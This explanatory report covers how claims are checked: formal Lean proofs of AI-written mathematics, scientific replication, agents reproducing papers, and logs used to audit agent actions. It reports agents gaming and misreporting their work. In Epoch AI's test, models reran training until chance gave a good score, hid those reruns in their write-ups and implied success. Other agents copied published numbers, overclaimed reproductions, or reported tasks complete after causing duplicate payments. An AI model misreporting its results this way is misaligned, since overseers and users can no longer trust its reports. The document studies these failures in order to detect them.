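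For about 38 of the roughly 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The paper's main Lean theorem is a corollary, which Buzzard considers impressive in itself. The Lean code proves this corollary but doesn't confirm the conjecture.

OpenAI had said only that the code accompanied the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formalisations were finished. But a reader who assumed that a paper with Lean code had had its main theorem checked would have been wrong in about 13% of cases.

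Checking that a formal statement matches the intended theorem can be a large job. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the formal statement means. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list.

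Buzzard considers the successful proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This reasoning works for some errors. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But if a definition were loose enough to cover extra groups, the theorem would be weaker and could still be proved.

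Even compiling the code can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile. This is the "undecided" verdict from the first section. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled.

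Buzzard stressed that people hadn't yet done all four tests for many of OpenAI's papers, though he had no reason to expect failures. Three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

Artificial Wasteland asked the same questions about 26 Lean files behind claims on its own pages. Two files needed repairs because they no longer compiled under the latest version of Lean, and all 26 then passed the six kernel checks. But 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. AI agents compared the statements with the files, so they may have missed other mismatches.

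In a much larger project, Meta reported in 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. It said it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of them. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who looked through that book's statements and couldn't find one without a fatal error. Meta had mostly used other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

### Whether Navier–Stokes was the intended problem

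The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for settling whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the equations give an infinite speed at some point. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can. In OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes on his blog, agents took about 88 hours to find the argument, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalise and check it in Lean.

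The formal theorem is proved and answers the prize question as the institute wrote it. The dispute is about whether this was the right question. OpenAI's proof uses an outside force designed to make the fluid blow up. According to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, the official problem statement from 2000 explicitly allows such a force, but most experts had been thinking about a fluid without one. Shortly after the announcement, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method can't be extended to that case.

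In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup with no outside force, again with a version that a computer can check. Terence Tao (2026) reported the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. The problem now has an answer both with and without an outside force.

OpenAI's Lean statement matches the official problem, so comparing the two would not have revealed this disagreement. Checking whether a theorem is the intended one therefore also depends on whose intention counts. The prize rules determine that for the prize, but they don't determine which result mathematicians find most important.

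### Whether the written proof is sound

OpenAI published a paper in ordinary mathematical language alongside the Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the code establishes the theorem, but argue that it provides no assurance that the paper's argument is correct. They say they aren't claiming the paper is wrong.

The problem comes from how AI systems usually turn written proofs into Lean. The system starts with a correct formal statement and a written proof, and revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it. Nothing in this process requires the Lean proof to follow the written one. If the written proof contains an error, a faithful translation would fail, so the system can succeed only by departing from the original argument.

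Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)². They asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof using the correct factors. Someone who saw only that the Lean version passed might conclude that the written proof was right.

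They then compared parts of OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and described two mismatches in detail. In one, the paper solves an equation involving a smooth, repeating function F of two variables, and bounds the first m derivatives of the solution using m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorems need m + 5, which makes the Lean result weaker.

The paper's version of this estimate appears to be correct. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers, where |k| measures how rapidly the wave varies.

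- If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of wave k is at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m+4).
- Solving the equation multiplies the wave by at most a constant times (1 + |k|), by an earlier bound in the paper.
- Taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^m.

Together these give (1 + |k|)^−3. In two dimensions, the sum over all waves is finite whenever the exponent is below −2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses five and gets an exponent of −4, which also works. The mismatch here seems to reflect a less economical Lean proof, not an error in the paper.

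The other mismatch is in the part of the argument showing that two solutions with the same starting conditions must be identical. The paper bounds a term involving pressure using the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place. To prove its bound, the paper cites a standard theorem, while the Lean code takes a different route that needs only a simpler special case of that theorem. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare, so the Lean code doesn't confirm the one in the paper.

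OpenAI describes the code as formalising the *results* in its papers. This is true of the main theorem whether or not the proofs match. It is less clear for intermediate results such as these two bounds, which the paper states but the Lean code replaces with different ones.

One remedy would be to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary language and publish that. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would then have to check that this translation was faithful, which is the same problem again. Their objection holds if the goal is to validate the original paper, but if the goal is only to give readers a sound explanation, the new text can replace the old one and mathematicians can review it as they would any other paper.

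Some mathematicians also want more than the assurance that a theorem is true. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that he is trusting an authority until he has studied the argument and convinced himself. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), researchers working on fluid equations have begun to use Lean to establish that they were the first to prove a theorem, before they write a readable explanation.

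The distinction between the theorem and the written argument matters most to people who want to build on part of a paper. A mathematician who needs only OpenAI's main theorem can rely on the Lean proof, but one who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate has to check the paper's argument for it or settle for the five-derivative version that Lean has verified.

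## Repeating scientific results

Anyone with a proof checker can repeat every step of a formal proof and get the same answer each time. Most scientific results also depend on data, and on choices about how to collect and analyse them, so another party can repeat them in more than one way. Suppose researchers survey 500 people and report that those who sleep less earn less. Another party could run the researchers' code on their data, analyse the data with their own methods, or survey another 500 people.

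Terms for these checks vary. The *Submissions* page of the journal Replication Research uses *reproduction* for work on the same data and *replication* for work on different data. Here, reproduction means rerunning the original code, and *reanalysis* means doing a new analysis of the same data.

| Check | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Missing files, miscopied numbers, results the code doesn't produce | Mistakes in the code, unsuitable methods, flukes in the sample |
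| Reanalysis | Coding mistakes, conclusions that depend on one choice of method | Flukes or bias in the sample, faulty measurements |
| Replication | Flukes in the original sample, effects that appear only in the original setting | Design flaws that both studies share |

A successful reproduction is only weak evidence that a replication would succeed. If a researcher tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, and none has a real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. If one does, anyone who reruns the code on the same data will get the same false result.

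Reproduction still catches many problems. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 teams checked 64 recent articles from that journal. When teams started from the articles' final datasets, they fully reproduced the results in 58.2% of cases and failed completely in 9.0%. When they started from the raw data, they fully reproduced the results in 28.4% of cases and failed completely in 37.3%. A final dataset already reflects decisions about whom to exclude and how to build each variable, so a team that starts there can't check those decisions.

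### Different answers from the same data

In one experiment, 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) randomly sampled 20 of those teams. On average, 58.5% of a team's statistical models showed no clear effect, 22.1% showed a negative one and 19.4% a positive one. The teams' written conclusions varied more than their numbers did. Across all 73 teams, the share of tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions.

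That experiment covered a single contentious question. *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a project, published in *Nature* in 2026, that repeated the exercise with 100 papers. More than 450 researchers reanalysed the original datasets, each testing one claim from a paper. They reached the same conclusion as the original paper in 74% of reanalyses and the opposite one in 2%, and most of the rest were inconclusive.

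Agreement on the size of the effect was much lower. Only 34% of reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original figure, and 57% came within 0.20. So whether a reanalysis confirms a paper depends on whether the claim is about the direction or size of an effect, and on how much difference the checker allows.

The average effect was also smaller in the reanalyses, at 0.49 standard deviations compared with 0.73 in the original papers. This may be because authors tend to publish the analysis that gives the larger effect. But a reanalysis can't show which estimate is closer to the truth, since several methods may be defensible and all of them use the same sample.

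### What happens when people collect new data

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group led by the psychologist Brian Nosek, published its attempts to replicate 100 psychology studies. Only 39% of the attempts matched the original results (The New York Times, 2026). Nosek then worked with cancer biologists to replicate 50 experiments on animals and human cells, and they reproduced fewer than half of the results.

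The largest recent project is SCORE, which ran for seven years and involved 865 researchers. *Nature* published its replication results in April 2026 as *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. The replicators tested 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. All the claims were positive results, meaning that the original papers had reported an effect. Replicators used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed their plans in advance.

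The replications showed a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 151 claims (55.1%). The success rate was 49% when counted by paper, according to *Science*'s news story *Across the social sciences, half of research doesn't replicate* (2026). *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports that success rates in psychology were similar to those in economics, education, business, sociology and political science.

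### Why a failed replication may not refute the original

A replication can fail because the original effect doesn't exist or because the new study had too little *statistical power*, the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Suppose an original study only just reached statistical significance and its estimate is exactly right. A replication with the same sample size has about a 50% chance of reaching significance, because random variation is as likely to push the new estimate below the threshold as above it.

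How strongly a failed replication counts against an effect depends on the replication's statistical power. Suppose an effect has a 50% chance of being real before the replication, and a replication of a nonexistent effect succeeds 2.5% of the time.

| Power of the replication | Chance that the effect is real after a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 34% |
| 64% | 27% |
| 99.6% | Under 1% |

SCORE's replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the effects that the original papers reported. However, published effects tend to be too large, because a study is more likely to reach significance and be published when chance has inflated its estimate. If the real effect were half the reported size, a replication calculated to have 99.6% power would have about 64%. The SCORE researchers expected some decline because they replicated only positive results.

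Conditions may also have differed between the two studies. The replicators may have recruited people in another country or decade, or left out a step that the original authors never wrote down. *Score* (2026), a blog post about the project, reports that the researchers attribute some failures to incomplete reporting and others to small differences in method that can legitimately change the result. Any failed replication can be explained this way, so the explanation is convincing only if someone names the condition that matters and shows that the effect returns when they restore it.

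### How replicators decide what counts as success

Statistical significance in the original direction is only one possible criterion for a successful replication. The SCORE team tried thirteen criteria, which gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%.

In an invented example, an original study estimates an effect of 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.89. A larger replication estimates 0.15, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.31.

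| Criterion | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Is the replication's effect significant? | Its interval includes zero | Failure |
| Is the replication's estimate inside the original interval? | 0.15 is between 0.11 and 0.89 | Success |
| Is the original estimate inside the replication's interval? | 0.50 is above 0.31 | Failure |
| Do the two studies combined show an effect? | The combined estimate is 0.20, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.34 | Success |

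These criteria test different things. There is probably some effect here, but it is probably much smaller than the original study reported. Some criteria are also easier to meet when the original study was imprecise. A small original study has a wide interval around its estimate, so the replication's estimate can easily fall inside it.

López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested such methods on simulated studies resembling those in SCORE. At typical sample sizes, the methods didn't reliably show whether a replication had succeeded, because one original study and one replication often contain too little information. In many cases, the verdict should therefore be "undecided", as it should be for a security test whose server never started.

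López-Nicolás also reanalysed the SCORE data with methods that combine each original study with its replication and correct for possible bias in the original. Depending on the method, 59.2% to 81.3% of the pairs showed evidence of some effect, but the combined estimates were much closer to the replication's figure than to the original's. A replicator who chose among these criteria after seeing the data could reach almost any verdict, so the criterion has to be chosen beforehand.

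### Agents that reproduce published papers

Agents are now good at rerunning other people's code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 54 social science papers, giving them each paper's data and code. Claude Code got every tested result right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex for 35.8%. Codex often failed because a software package was missing or because the code pointed to a folder on the original author's computer. Claude Code fixed all such problems itself.

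These figures measure the agents, not the papers, because in all but ten tasks the researchers kept only results that came out the same all three times they ran the code by hand.

In those ten tasks, some of the necessary data or code was missing, so the right answer was that nobody could reproduce the result. Both agents recognised this every time when they had only the replication files. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because the agents tended to copy the number from the paper. Claude Code's score comes from 30 runs, three per task, of which 19 were correct, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. A simple remedy is to hide the published answer from the agent that runs the code, as security testers do with planted secrets, and have someone else compare that answer with the agent's result.

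Without the original code, agents can often recover a paper's conclusion but rarely its exact numbers. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 estimates from a 2014 paper on immigration and social policy. Both agents matched the published estimates when they had the code. With only a description of the methods, they matched at most about 1% exactly, but got the direction and significance right for 68.6% (Claude Code) and 77.8% (Codex).

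Much of the difference came from details that the paper left out. In one survey year, for example, an income of 999,996 meant "no answer", and only the original program showed how the authors had handled it. A mismatch in the numbers may therefore come from gaps in the paper's documentation rather than an error in its result.

Machine learning papers are often hard to reproduce because code, data or experimental details are missing. For *RECLAIM* (2026), Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues selected 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading conference, and chose in advance one result from each for agents to reproduce. One target was 79.42% accuracy at classifying satellite images. Four agents each attempted every paper once.

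| What the original authors had released | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and the trained model | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| Data only | 15% |

The agents claimed 128 successful reproductions in 400 attempts, and an auditor confirmed 73. The auditor was another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, instructed to treat each agent's report as unverified and trace each number to the run that produced it. It could recalculate scores from saved outputs, but it didn't repeat the experiments. It agreed fairly well with human graders who hadn't seen its scores.

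The agents both overreported and underreported their successes. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, but the auditor confirmed only 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19, but the auditor confirmed 27. Nine attempts failed mainly because the agent reported a number from the authors' files instead of measuring it.

In another 76 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a result outside the permitted range. The cause could have been a mistake by the agent, random variation, different hardware or an error in the paper. Nobody had reproduced these papers by hand on the same machines, so Salunkhe and colleagues couldn't tell which. They left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the success rates they report are not those of the best current models. For comparison, they cite an earlier project in which a person tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without using the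 original code and succeeded with 162 (64%). That project covered different papers and judged success by a different standard.

### People and agents working together

*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, by Abid, describes a 19-day event in 2026 in which 1,221 people used coding agents to check 2,226 papers from ICML, another machine learning conference. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. The participants fully reproduced 266 papers (12%). The papers contained about 16 claims each, so verifying one claim may provide little evidence about a paper's main result.

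For 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results. In each case, either at least one team was wrong or the teams tested different versions of the claim, so a single reproduction by a person with an agent isn't dependable. The organisers seem to have expected this. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers instructed the automated judge not to trust a team's assessment of its own work, and that they rechecked every claim that a paper was false. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, they also read the teams' records before awarding prizes.

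Agents can also search for problems at a scale people couldn't match. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an automated process on the data and code for 4,452 economics articles. It flagged discrepancies with the published findings, including those in appendices, in 3,460 of the articles (78%). An article counts once whether it has a wrong digit in an appendix or a reversed conclusion, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the economics literature is unreliable. The flags are most useful for showing people where to check.

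### When agents report their own discoveries

An agent that reproduces a paper has a published number to aim for. A claimed new result has no such number, so an observer has to judge both the result and its importance. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test of this kind by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours on specialised chips and had to invent a better way to train a model. The researchers compared the models' inventions with a recent human one that neither model had seen.

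Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain once the researchers allowed for its slower training and excluded improvements that broke the spirit of the task. Fable 5's method didn't help, but both models implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up at all.

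An agent can inflate a result by repeating the same training run and reporting only the best score, even though that score is genuine. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average. An observer who rescored the chosen model on the same test would get the same inflated number. To expose the inflation, the observer has to train the model again several times and report the average, or see a complete list of the runs.

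The write-ups also presented existing ideas as new. In a later test, GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method derived from the human invention, which it had apparently learned from its training data, but it didn't acknowledge the source. Someone had to compare the method with earlier work to discover this, because rerunning the code would not have revealed it.

Even when an agent reports all its numbers fairly, its conclusion may not follow from them. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues had Claude Code test the immigration hypothesis 20 times under ordinary instructions, and in 10% of runs it concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. When they told it to look for supporting results, the share rose to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. The agent had mostly stopped applying an explicit rule for turning estimates into a conclusion, such as requiring four of six estimates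 to be negative and significant. An observer who reran the analysis would have found no error in the numbers. The experimenters asked for this bias, so the result doesn't show how often it arises by itself, but it does show why a checker should fix the decision rule in advance.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that the data a model receives has changed from what it was built for. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers, and so already knew the subjects well, then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

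They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, and the agents supplied code to reproduce every result. The problem was the agents' conclusions. In the study of changing data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the human paper, called this "a huge leap".

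The agents had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same criticisms. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and didn't rethink the experiments. Both papers were poor, so the study can't show whether those AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

The human grades warrant some caution because the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already chosen their own approach to each question. Two papers is also a very small sample, though a repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar failings. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews, along with the agent's paper and logs for the study whose human counterpart is now public, so other experts can check the grading.

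### Claims settled in the laboratory

Some claims take less judgement to check because a physical measurement can settle them. Suppose an AI system designs 100 new proteins, each intended to bind to a target molecule. A laboratory makes all 100 and finds that 11 bind.

Each design is in effect a claim that a protein will bind to its target. Anyone who accepted all 100 claims without testing them would be wrong about 89. An 11% success rate can still be very useful if the designs are tested. If designs succeeded independently, a laboratory that made 20 more would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. The real chance could be lower, since designs for a difficult target may all fail.

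The measurement doesn't depend on how convincing the system's explanation is, but it tests only a narrow claim. If people or other software helped choose which designs to test, the 11% wouldn't measure the system's ability alone. A protein that binds to its target in the laboratory may still be useless as a medicine.

### Replaying work that involves a language model

A language model's output varies between runs, so a checker has to decide whether a claim is about a past run or future ones. Suppose a company reports that its agent completed 14 of 20 tasks. An auditor should rescore the recorded outputs to check the company's count, but has to run the agent again to find out whether it would do as well next time.

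Rescoring should give exactly the same answer. *ClaimReceipt*, the system described in the first section for checking simulated markets, rescored 792 recorded transactions from experiments with language models, and every figure matched.

This works only if the record contains everything the claim depends on. *ClaimReceipt* defines evidence as sufficient for a claim if no two possible runs leave the same evidence with the claim true of one and false of the other. In the simulated market, a buyer's benefit depends on how much they privately value each item. Two sales could have identical transcripts and prices but different benefits, so a transcript isn't enough to check the claimed benefit.

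Even when a repeat matches the original result exactly, the result may still be due to chance. In one experiment, a safeguard on the sellers appeared to improve the outcome by 37.6 on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −34.2 to 109.3. *ClaimReceipt* confirmed the arithmetic but returned "inconclusive" on whether the effect was stable.

To find out whether a result would recur, the checker has to sample new outputs and compare them with the originals. One different outcome means little. For example, an agent that succeeds at a task 30% of the time will usually fail a single rerun, but it will fail ten in a row only about 3% of the time. If the company's agent completed 14 of 20 tasks and then 10 of 20 similar ones, the difference could easily be due to chance. If it completed 140 of 200 and then 100 of 200, that would be strong evidence that something had changed, perhaps the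 model itself.

When each run produces a number, the checker can compare whole distributions. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to compare the agents' estimates with those of human teams. This distance is the largest difference, at any value, between the share of the agents' estimates below that value and the share of the human teams' estimates below it. The distance between Claude Code and the human teams was 0.22 for attitudes to government support for jobs, which was not statistically significant, and a statistically significant 0.38 for a combined measure of support for social policy.

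Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that two distributions are the same, because a large difference can go undetected in a small sample. In the same comparison, a distance of 0.24 on one question wasn't significant, while 0.21 on another was. As with human replications, the checker should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and collect enough runs to detect it.

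The comparison is also unfair if the original runs were selected from a larger set, as they were in Epoch AI's test. *ClaimReceipt* guards against this by having the experimenter sign a list of all planned runs before the first one starts. In a trial with 30 planned runs, the researchers removed one record, and the system reported that it could no longer confirm that the results were complete. The system can't detect runs that were never on the list. An independent party who draws a new sample doesn't need the list to judge whether the result recurs, but has to pay for the experiment again.

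## Actions that cannot safely be repeated

An observer can't safely check a payment by repeating it, because that would charge the customer twice. For actions like this, the observer has to look for the effect of the original action in a record that another system writes. A bank's ledger shows whether money moved, a mail gateway's log shows which messages left a company, and a database shows whether a booking changed.

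Each of these records covers only what its own system handles. A ledger can show that $500 reached an account, but not whether anyone approved the transfer. Checking a claim about an agent's conduct therefore often requires several records.

### Comparing three logs

The email example in the first section is part of a longer case that Zhao constructed for teaching. A firm's agent emails documents to outsiders, and the firm says that a person approves every external email. Zhao narrows this to a claim an auditor could check. A signed-in person must have approved every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March before it was sent, and each approval must name the recipient and the attachment. The new claim is weaker than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch of documents.

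The agent logs what it sends, and an authorisation server run by another team logs approvals. Every external email passes through a mail gateway, which logs the recipient and a fingerprint of any attachment. The gateway's log shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account.

| Email | Agent's log | Authorisation server's log | Verdict on the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names an approval | A user approved this recipient and attachment four seconds before delivery | Meets the policy |
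| tx-23 | Shows a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but names no approval | Complete, with no matching approval | Violates the policy |
| tx-31 | Names no approval | A storage migration destroyed that hour's entries | Undecided |
| Fourth email | No entry | No matching approval | Undecided, because someone else may have used the account |

The single violation, tx-23, contradicts the firm's claim about March. The user may well have wanted to send that email, but the only evidence is a confirmation that the agent's own software wrote, and the policy requires an approval on the server.

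### What the logs have to rule out

Zhao sets out three conditions that the evidence would have to meet before an auditor could support the claim, even if tx-23 had never happened and the server's log were intact.

An independent record has to cover every action. The auditor compares it with the agent's log to find emails that the agent didn't log and logged emails that never went out.

Each approval also has to specify the exact action. If a user approved only "send the contract", the agent could attach a different document or choose a different recipient, and the approval would still seem to cover it, so the policy requires each approval to include the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint.

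Finally, the auditor has to test for missing entries separately from altered ones. Suppose the agent sends two approved emails in March and logs both, but may also have sent an unapproved one without logging it. The signed log is identical in either case, because a signature protects only the entries that exist. An auditor who reads only this log has to answer "undecided", since "supported" would be wrong if there were three emails and "contradicted" would be wrong if there were two. The gateway's log would show whether there was a third email, provided the log is accurate and no email can leave by another route.

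Reading the agent's log more carefully doesn't solve this problem. Dai and colleagues gave altered records of agents' runs to language models and a panel of people, and the best reader noticed only half of the alterations.

Although tx-23 alone refuted the claim, even a large random sample of approved emails wouldn't fully establish it. If 1% of emails lacked approval, a random sample of 300 would include none of them only about 5% of the time. So if 300 emails drawn at random from the gateway's log all had approval, that would be good evidence that fewer than about 1% lacked it. In a month with 10,000 emails, there could still be nearly 100 violations.

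### Checking the database after the agent finishes

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the booking's list of special requests is still empty. The conversation looks successful, and the traveller discovers the problem at check-in.

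ThinkingBox is a test environment that catches such failures by running agents on simulated company systems. The agent can change records only through the tools for its task, while the checker reads the records directly. In the hotel task, the checker compares fingerprints of the final and expected databases. The run fails if the agent makes an extra change or misses a required one, but the agent can take any route to the right result. A language model judges only what the database can't show, such as whether the agent warned that a quiet room might not be available.

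*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran each model 20 times on each of 507 benchmark workflows in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its runs and GPT-5.4 passed 65.4%, but Opus was much more consistent. It passed all 20 runs on 48% of the workflows, compared with 25% for GPT-5.4.

GPT-5.4 also succeeded at least once on 91% of the workflows. That matters if a user can discard failed attempts, as a programmer can discard a bad draft. Each ThinkingBox run starts from fresh records, but a real company can't discard a refund that has already gone to the wrong customer.

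A tool call can look correct and still leave the wrong records behind. This was the main problem in 27.8% of failures by o3-pro, an older model, and 2.0% of failures by Claude Opus 5. Given each model's failure rate, that is about 22% of all o3-pro runs and 0.7% of all Claude Opus 5 runs. For every model, most failures involved a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent didn't recover. Some agents carried on as if the action had worked. A log of tool calls would show many of these errors, but an observer needs the final records to know whether the agent corrected them.

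### When the reply gets lost

An agent can also cause a second effect itself by retrying an action when it doesn't know whether the first attempt worked. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that requests a $500 transfer, which succeeds, but the reply never arrives. The agent can't distinguish this from a request that never reached the bank, and if it tries again, the customer pays $1,000.

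Xu and colleagues tested three families of models on 282 high-risk actions with unclear outcomes. In 39.8% of 10,152 trials, the agent requested the same action again. The rate was highest after a lost reply, at 58.0%.

A repeated request doesn't always have a second effect, so Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, counted effects rather than requests. Li's benchmark, LIMBO, simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and records every effect in a ledger that the agents can't see. When a reply was lost, six leading models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked whether it had taken effect before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18% of runs.

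Those agents had instructions to do everything exactly once. Li removed that instruction for some of the models and looked at the faults that an immediate check could resolve. Duplicates rose from 4% to 7% for the leading models and from 29% to 51% for the weaker ones.

Checking for the effect before resending a request helps much less when the original request is still on its way. In one LIMBO test, the request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it. Agents often checked too early, found nothing and sent another request, and the leading models caused duplicates in 56% of runs. In another test, the network delivered one request twice, but the agent received an ordinary success message, so no error prompted it to check. The leading models had duplicates in 74% of those runs.

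The agents reported that the task was complete in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate. Anyone relying on their reports would have had little reason to check the ledger.

Li proves that checking before a retry can't guarantee that an action happens exactly once when nobody knows how long a request might take. Suppose the agent waits ten minutes, finds no transfer and sends the request again. This is the right decision if the original request never arrives, but if it arrives after eleven minutes, the customer pays twice. The agent can't tell the two cases apart from the evidence it has at ten minutes. An agent that never retries avoids this risk but leaves some transfers undone. An independent observer faces the same uncertainty, so an empty ledger soon after a timeout doesn't show that the transfer failed.

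Agents can do worse with a record they trust too much than with no record. When the leading models could not check whether an action had taken effect, they asked a human operator for help in 87% of runs with certain faults and duplicated the action in 13%. When they could read an up-to-date record, they mostly relied on it and duplicated the action in 28%.

### Preventing a second effect

Waiting before checking works if there is a short, known limit on how long a request can take. With LIMBO's 90-second delay, the action took effect exactly once in 99% of runs when the wait was two minutes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour brought this to only 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 minutes.

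A more reliable remedy is a *request key*, a unique identifier that the agent sends with its request. The receiving system performs the action only once per key and returns the original result for any repeat. The agent can then safely retry with the same key, even if it doesn't know whether its first request arrived.

In LIMBO's original setup, only the billing service and one social media platform accepted keys. Li then made keys available for every action that could cause a duplicate. The table shows the share of runs with duplicates for four models, one of them much weaker than the others.

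| What happened | Few services accept keys | Keys available throughout |
|---|---|---|
| The action succeeded, but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% |
| The action succeeded, but the service returned an error | 21% | 6% |
| Half of a batch succeeded before a timeout | 25% | 0% |
| The request arrived late | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Overall, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The agents usually used keys when they could. None of 432 retries of late requests caused a duplicate when the agent reused its original key. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. The software that runs an agent could prevent both mistakes by assigning one key to each intended action.

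The same software can also make matters worse by automatically resending a request after an error, as many programs do. When Li added this feature, the share of runs with the right effects and no duplicates fell from 72% to 50%, because the software repeated actions before the agent could check anything.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that a system may honour a key only for a limited time, so a later retry could cause a duplicate. The reply to a repeated key also describes the original request, so it doesn't show that the effect is still in place. Someone may have reversed it since.

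A second transfer can have a valid-looking approval even if the user approved only one. Many systems issue a single-use permission, called a token, after the user confirms an action. If the reply gets lost, the agent may ask for permission again and receive a new token. Xu and colleagues prevent this by storing a lasting record of the user's confirmation, the exact action and how many times the agent may perform it. The system matches later requests for the same action to that record and reuses its request key.

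In Xu and colleagues' tests, this prevented every duplicate as long as the receiving system honoured the key, but duplicates returned when the system ignored it. The method also depends on recognising when two requests mean the same thing. After they added rules for each tool, it wrongly treated about three of 324 pairs of equivalent requests as different, down from about 45.

Reversing an extra action is a weaker remedy. If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one payment, the final balance is correct, but the customer was without the money for a time. An observer who checks only the balance would miss the extra charge, which is visible in the individual entries. LIMBO counts such a case as a duplicate. Some effects can't be reversed at all. For example, deleting a sent email from the agent's records doesn't remove it from the recipient's inbox.

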